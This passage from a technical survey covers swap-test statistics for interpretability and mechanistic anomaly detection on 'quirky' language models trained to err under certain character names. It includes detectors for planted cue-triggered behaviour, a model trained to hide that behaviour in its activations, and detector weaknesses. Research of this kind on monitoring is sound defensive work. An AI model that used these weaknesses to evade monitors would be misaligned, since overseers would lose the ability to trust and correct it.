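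In Asiaee's experiments, directed sampling did not make certification faster. For a version with a success rate of about 92%, plain random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests to certify a rate of at least 90%, while two kinds of directed sampling took 1,708 and 3,800. Plain sampling also had the lowest median for showing that a version was below 70%, with 88 tests compared with 118 and 201, although Asiaee considers directed sampling more useful for exposing poor versions. These medians come from only five runs each. Directed sampling may still be a quick way to collect failures for closer study, but these figures don't measure that.

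### One new input

For a single new input, only the choice of partners is random. If the researcher draws them independently from the reference set, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 0.1 at 95% confidence with 185 swaps and a margin of 0.05 with 738. If 59 swaps all succeed, they support a score of at least 95% with the same confidence. With a reference set of only 200 inputs, the researcher could try them all and get the exact score for that set.

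Campos and colleagues used 16 partners, which is few by this standard. Sixteen successes out of 16 support a lower bound of only 83% on the success rate, and Hoeffding's margin for 16 swaps is 0.34. They also used the same 16 partners for every program, which makes the scores easier to compare but means that an unlucky choice would affect all of them. They aimed to rank verdicts by reliability, and a rough score may be good enough for that.

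Testing a new input both as a source and as a base takes two sets of swaps. For 95% confidence that both conclusions are right, each set needs 72 successes instead of 59. Testing 100 new inputs in one direction, with 95% confidence that all the certificates are right, takes 149 successes for each input. These numbers come from dividing δ by the number of conclusions, a correction Asiaee also recommends.

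The choice of partners affects what the score means. It is best to use only partners for which the causal model predicts a change, and to report that choice with the score. In the three-bit example, one of the new inputs scored 0% as a source when its partners were the six familiar inputs, but 25% when its partners were all eight inputs.

### Counting forward passes

*PatchLens* (2026) explains that a basic swap experiment takes three forward passes, one on each of the two inputs and one with the copied state. If the researcher runs the reference inputs once and stores their activations, each new input then takes one pass of its own plus one per swap. Swapping in both directions therefore takes 119 passes with 59 partners and 371 with 185. When the new input is the base, the layers before the aligned site do the same computation in every swapped run, so the researcher can run them just once.

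Long answers, as in the price task, multiply the number of passes, although with standard caching each pass after the first processes only the newest token. Campos and colleagues avoided the extra passes by asking for a single-token verdict. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that each additional layer or position searched requires another full pass, so finding a site also takes a lot of compute, though a frozen alignment needs no search.

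Mapping a whole region takes many more swaps. In their 2021 study of language inference, Geiger and colleagues ran a million ordered swaps among 1,000 inputs for each variable and candidate site. Li and colleagues needed about 262,000 for their 512 prompts about people and containers. Adding one new input to a graph of 1,000 takes just 2,000 swaps. The greedy search for groups adds no passes because it uses only the finished graph.

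A million swaps among 1,000 inputs are also much less informative than a million independent ones, because each input takes part in about 2,000 of them. If the swaps were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.0014. His version for averages over all pairs counts 1,000 inputs as 500 independent tests and gives a margin of 0.06.

With v variables and a separate source for each, a complete check of n inputs requires n^(v+1) combinations, or a billion for 1,000 inputs and two variables. Random sampling avoids this growth because the sample size given by Hoeffding's formula doesn't depend on the number of possible swaps. But a single average could hide a failure that occurs only when two particular variables change together. Testing every group of variables separately requires 2^v − 1 sets of swaps. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with one variable, and they warn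 that when several variables interact, small errors may accumulate and make it hard to find large groups with a high IIA.

Researchers learn the alignment only once, but this usually takes much more computation than testing new inputs, because each fit requires many training swaps and is typically repeated at many sites. To find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues first tried four sizes, from 32 to 2,048 dimensions, at widely spaced layers. They then searched the most promising area more closely and settled on layer 14. Researchers can test a new input without repeating any of this. If the developer retrains the network, however, they have to check the alignment on familiar inputs again and may have to learn a new one.

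### Inputs for which the causal model makes no prediction

More swaps don't help if the variable has no value on the new input. A prompt might give a price in euros and the bounds in dollars without an exchange rate, or describe the item only as "fairly cheap". It is then unclear whether the price is above the lower bound. Similarly, a variable for a city's main language has no single value if the city has two. Someone could extend the variable's definition to cover such cases, but a failed swap might then be due to the extension rather than a change in the network.

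Sometimes the variable has a value but nobody knows it. Campos and colleagues could tell whether a program was correct because they had tests for it. For a new program without tests, a researcher can check whether the internal state encodes the verdict the model gave, but not whether it encodes the correct one. The swap test is most practical when a simple program can compute the variable from the input, as with prices.

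The causal model must also predict the output after the swap. Suppose the new input is a multiple-choice question with five options and the answer is the fifth. If we copy the state for "fifth option" into a question with four options, there is no answer at that position, so no output would count as a success. The same happens when we copy "fifteenth item" into a list of ten. The reference set therefore has to include inputs with enough options or items for the copied position to exist.

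An input also cannot be tested if it lacks the aligned site. In the experiment on cities, Li and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed only in the city, and swapped states at the last token of the city's name. A prompt that says "the capital of France" instead of "Paris" has no such token. Using another token, such as "France", would be a new, untested alignment.

### Missing partners and impossible values

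In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* described a related method that replaces activations only with ones from inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. But an input may have no equivalent in the dataset. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at tokens 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at tokens 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web text probably contains only one such text.

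Ordinary interchange interventions are less restrictive because the partner can have a different value. But the check for a swap's side effects pairs the new input with a familiar one that has the same value, so it has the same problem when no such input exists. This is especially common for continuous variables such as an exact price, where hardly any two inputs match. Redwood Research experimented with a version that permits approximately equal values, but several conceptual questions about it remained open.

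Researchers who write a suitable partner themselves have to confirm that the network answers it correctly and that the alignment works on it.

Some values never occur on any input. For instance, when GPT-2 adds three numbers between 1 and 10, the sum of the first two is at most 20. The causal model can predict the output for a sum of 25, but no input in this range produces that sum, so there is no state to copy. Someone could push the activations further in the same direction, but could not tell which state should count as 25. An input with larger numbers, such as 15, 10 and 5, would produce a suitable state if the network adds them correctly.

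Some combinations of values are impossible even though each value occurs on its own. A price can't be both below the lower bound and above the upper bound, but a researcher can create this combination by copying the two comparisons from separate source prompts. The causal model then predicts "No". Whether the network also outputs "No" is poor evidence about real prompts, since none of them contain such a price.

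### Free-form answers

*PLOT* (2026), a study of how to locate variables in networks, defines IIA by whether the output after a swap matches the predicted output under a task-specific rule. The rule is obvious for "Yes" and "No" answers but not for a paragraph of advice. Another language model could judge whether the outputs match, but its mistakes would affect the score. If it rejected 5% of correct outputs, even a perfect alignment would score only about 95%, and more swaps wouldn't change that.

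The way agreement is measured can also change the conclusion. In one of Asiaee's comparisons, with half the units swapped, agreement was 67% when only the top answer counted and 58% when the full probabilities counted, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. With at most a fifth of the units swapped, there was no detectable difference between the two measures. Researchers therefore need to choose the measure before they see the results.

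### From a sample to a region

If 59 random pairs from a region all succeed, up to 5% of its swaps could still fail. Those failures might be spread evenly across inputs, or one input in 20 might fail every time. A stronger claim is that at least 95% of inputs, when used as sources, succeed in at least 95% of their swaps. To support it, a researcher could draw 62 inputs at random and test each as a source with 59 newly drawn partners. If all 3,658 swaps succeed, the claim holds with 95% confidence. Ruling out every exception would require testing every input with every partner, which is feasible for toy networks but not for language models.

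A certificate also applies only to the chosen D and Π. The smaller MNIST network that passed 99% of the mild swaps passed only 69% of the severe ones, so its 90% certificate for mild swaps would have badly overstated its accuracy on severe ones. Average scores under two distributions of swaps can differ by as much as the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of swaps. If the old distribution contained no inputs of the new kind, this distance is 1, and the old score puts no limit on the new one.

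Reweighting the old results can't help either, because Asiaee's weights work only if the researcher had some chance of drawing each swap that counts toward the target. When all the tests used familiar inputs, that chance was zero for any swap with a new kind of input.

A certificate doesn't show that the alignment is correct, even on the chosen distribution. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score reliably from establishing that the causal model captures the network's structure. In the three-bit example, the false claim passed every swap among familiar inputs, so random sampling from those inputs would have certified it at any level below 100%.

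### Live inputs in deployed models

No published study appears to have run swap tests on live inputs to a large deployed model, although a company could run such tests without publishing them. Campos and colleagues come closest, scoring individual new programs with a 30-billion-parameter model, but all of their problems came from benchmarks. They note that developers already use ordinary probes as a first stage of monitoring, because probes read activations that the model computes anyway.

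Researchers can test explanations of behavior in the wild without interchange interventions. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edit the prompt and check whether the model's behavior changes. They also gave AI agents tools for reading activations and found that these agents predicted the effects of the edits no better than agents that only read the transcript. Editing a prompt requires no alignment and no causal model of the internals, so it works for many more requests, but it can't show which internal state caused a change.

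Testing one live request in 10,000 with 59 swap partners in both directions would increase total computation by about 1.2%, so computation alone wouldn't prevent live swap tests. Developers could also select the requests using a signal that takes little computation, such as value probing, much as Campos and colleagues suggest using such signals to decide which verdicts need more intensive checks. Finding requests that a causal model covers is harder. When a user asks for help with a letter, nobody has written down the relevant variables, their values and how the letter should change if one of those values changed. A narrow task that a deployed model repeats thousands of times, such as deciding whether an expense is within a fixed limit, would be much easier to test.

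## Detecting unusual processing without swaps: language models trained to err in some contexts

There is no causal model for most requests to a deployed network, and even where one exists, 119 forward passes per input may be too many. A detector can instead measure how closely the network's internal activity on a new input resembles its activity on familiar ones. This usually takes one forward pass and no hypothesis about what any part of the network represents. Researchers have tested such detectors on language models they trained to answer correctly in one context and make systematic errors in another.

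### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

The idea comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in 2022. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. Normally, the model predicts that a diamond will appear on camera because the diamond will still be there. If a thief tampers with the cameras, the model may make the same prediction for a different reason. ARC wants to find an explanation for the model's predictions in normal cases, then check whether it still applies to each new input. The swap test does much the same for a single variable, but ARC's explanation doesn't have to be understandable to people.

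*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as an input on which a model performs well, but for a different reason than the one behind its good average performance. The input need not be unusual, and a model may process a very strange input in the normal way. In one of ARC's examples, which resembles the three-bit task, a model is asked whether at least one of two statements is true. If it has always answered "yes" because the first statement was true, then answering "yes" because the second is true is an anomaly, even though the answer is correct.

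### Two ways of answering in one model

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a case in which the change of mechanism is known. They took eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of twelve sets of two-answer questions, which made 96 "quirky" models. Every prompt names a character, and the model should answer correctly if it is Alice but follow a faulty rule if it is Bob. For sums, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the right result, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 26. For product reviews, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

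The variable "the stated sum is correct" determines the answer when the prompt contains Alice's name, but a different variable determines it when the prompt contains Bob's. The first variable is still present in Bob's case. Mallen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the truth from the last layer, and the AUC was 0.862 for Bob's prompts and 0.867 for Alice's. Even classifiers trained only on Alice's easy questions partly recovered the truth on Bob's hard ones, with an AUC of up to 0.79.

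Bob's rule also gives many correct answers. For instance, both characters reject 12 + 14 = 27, so nobody could tell from this answer which rule the model followed.

### Distance from trusted activity

A simple anomaly detector works as follows:

1. Run the network on trusted inputs, such as Alice's easy questions, and take several measurements of its internal activity on each.
2. Compute the average of these measurements, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each one varies and which ones vary together.
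3. Take the same measurements on a new input, and call the result x.
4. Compute how far x is from the average, and flag the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The usual choice for the last step is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

With a single measurement, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also depends on how unusual their combination is. Suppose two measurements each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the two measurements normally rise and fall together.

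Mallen and colleagues trained a classifier at every layer to predict the answer, using Alice's easy questions, and took the classifiers' outputs as the measurements. This choice makes sense for Bob's errors because the middle layers tend to represent the truth in both contexts, while later layers sometimes follow the answer the model is about to give. When Bob's answer is wrong, the layers can disagree in a way they rarely do for Alice, much like the point (2, −2).

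The researchers tested whether the distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The average AUC was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of classifier, and close to 1 on most sets where the model had clearly learned both ways of answering. Disagreement between layers can't fully explain these scores, because Alice and Bob often give the same answer. EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, from the group behind the quirky models, points out that a detector could get a perfect score just by recognizing the names "Alice" and "Bob". When the group varied the names, the 2023 method did significantly worse.

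### New names and harder questions

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test inputs were hard questions with twelve other names of each kind. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and tried a wide range of measurements and scoring rules.

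The table shows results for four sets of questions. The "average" columns give the mean AUC across detectors. The "batch" columns give the AUC of a detector that also looks for unusual variation among all the unlabeled test inputs, so it can't be used on a single new input.

| Questions | Mistral, average | Mistral, batch | Llama, average | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
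| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.494 | 0.538 |
| Product reviews | 0.488 | 0.975 | 0.528 | 0.789 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks. Detection was generally worse where a model's behavior differed less between the two kinds of names, but most detectors also did badly on reviews, where the difference in behavior was large.

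Across all the sets, the Mahalanobis distance between ordinary activations had an average AUC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. On Mistral, the AUC was 0.83 for questions where both rules give the same answer and 0.79 where they give different answers. The detector therefore responds to the context or the mechanism rather than to errors, which is an advantage over correctness probes for someone checking an explanation.

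Most detectors that use activations made nearly the same distinctions. For example, the Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.99 with those of a detector that counts how many sparse autoencoder features are active for the first time. This fits a warning in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that such tools identify which features are active, not which mechanisms are active.

Another group of detectors comes closer to swaps by estimating how much the output would change if each attention head had its average activation instead of its actual one. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis scores, so these detectors pick up something different. For language inference in Mistral, one of them reached an AUC of 0.957, while the comparable detector based on activations scored 0.513. But they were worse overall, and simply combining the two kinds didn't help.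 The detectors based on averages also have no causal model to predict the new output.

### Small changes to the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and observe which inputs react in the same way. If two inputs depend on the same weights, a change that makes the network less sure of one answer should usually make it less sure of the other. The score of a new input x is

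score(x) = (1/n) × the sum over i of Corr( L(x; w), L(zᵢ; w) ).

Here z₁ to z_n are the trusted inputs, and L(x; w) is the penalty that the network with changed weights w receives on the answer it originally gave to x. The correlation is taken over all the changed versions of the weights. A random walk generates these versions, staying close to the original weights and favoring versions that still work well on another set of familiar inputs. A low score means that the trusted inputs don't account for how the network handles x.

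The main tests on language models used behavior that the researchers had planted to appear only in response to a particular cue. The new method's AUC was at least 0.98 in every setting, while detectors based on activations scored between 0.45 and 0.76 when the model had to infer the cue from context. Those detectors also did worse on a model trained to make the planted behavior look normal in its activations, but the new method was unaffected.

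Keenan and colleagues also got a perfect AUC on a quirky addition model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the test used the two original names, questions as difficult as the trusted ones, and a scoring method that needs all the test inputs at once. The batch detector in the table also scored 1.000 on addition, even with new names and harder sums.

This method also no longer saves compute. With 1,000 versions of the weights, it took 12 seconds per input on a 2-billion-parameter model, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. Each version needs its own forward pass on the new input, so the method takes several times the 119 passes needed to swap with 59 partners in both directions. About 250 versions were enough on an image model, but that would still take more passes than swapping.

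### Distances and swaps on the same prompt

The statement 12 + 14 = 27 under Bob's name shows how the two approaches differ. The model should answer "False", which is also the correct answer. Suppose researchers have found an alignment for "the stated sum is correct" on Alice's prompts, and now test this prompt in both directions:

- As the base, it receives the state for "correct" from one of Alice's prompts. The causal model predicts "True". If Bob's rule determines the answer, the model still says "False" and the swap fails.
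- As the source, it supplies the state for "incorrect" to one of Alice's prompts with a correct sum. If the truth is still in the same subspace, the answer changes from "True" to "False" and the swap succeeds.

Together, these results would show that the network still represents the variable but no longer uses it to produce the answer. A large Mahalanobis distance would show only that something is different. A distance measured inside the aligned subspace would be more specific, but it could miss this case because the state within that subspace may look normal.

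Nobody seems to have published this swap experiment. The closest is an intervention by Mallen and colleagues, who flipped the internal state along the direction that a classifier uses to read the truth. In Bob's contexts, flipping it in the middle layers had a fairly small effect on the answers, as one would expect if the truth doesn't govern them. However, they suggest that the altered states may have caused errors that built up over the later layers.

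Anomaly detectors can also flag inputs on which the variable is intact. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer 16 activations for the questions about city populations. The direction with the most variation separated Bob's prompts from Alice's, but the next one separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. A distance that includes both directions therefore also increases when only the difficulty of the question does. The shift was more extreme in the science questions, where over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false. Detectors did little better than chance on Mistral for these questions, probably in part because even Alice's hard questions looked unusual.

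The opposite error occurs when the trusted inputs already include more than one mechanism. For example, Gemma's correct answers about the middle of a list relied much less on position than those about the ends. If researchers had trusted every prompt with a correct answer, a detector would have treated the processing behind the middle answers as normal. Keenan and colleagues emphasize that researchers have to trust the mechanism on the trusted inputs as well as the answers. A reference set for swaps has at least passed a test for the claimed variable.

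However, a detector can flag changes that nobody thought to include in a causal model. In the three-bit example, the intermediate result o4 was false on every familiar input. A detector that measures the place where the network stores o4 would flag both new inputs, including the one that falsely passed every swap when used as the source. It would flag them even if o4 had no effect on the answer. Value probing and the region classifiers also avoid swaps on the new input, but unlike these detectors, they need an existing alignment.

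None of these studies compares anomaly scores with swap tests. Johnston et al. and Keenan et al. compare detectors with other detectors, while the earlier studies of swaps compared them with confidence scores and correctness probes. The quirky models would suit a direct comparison because researchers know which rule applies to each prompt. The comparison should include harmless changes, such as harder questions with Alice-like names, to measure false alarms as well as detections.

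### A detector first, then swaps

Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation detector that needs little compute on every input, with a low threshold, and then checking the inputs it flags with their own method, which needs more compute. Swaps could replace the second method when a causal model is available. These studies tested neither version.

How much computation this would save depends on the detector. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.82 on Mistral. If the distances of normal and unusual inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs would catch just over a third of the unusual ones. When unusual inputs are rare, this would take an average of about 7 forward passes per input instead of 119. To catch 90% of the unusual inputs, the threshold would have to flag about half of the normal ones, which would raise the average to about 60 passes.

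Swaps in the second stage can rule out false alarms about the claimed variable, but they can't catch inputs that the detector missed. Running swaps on a small random sample of the unflagged inputs would show how often the detector misses them.
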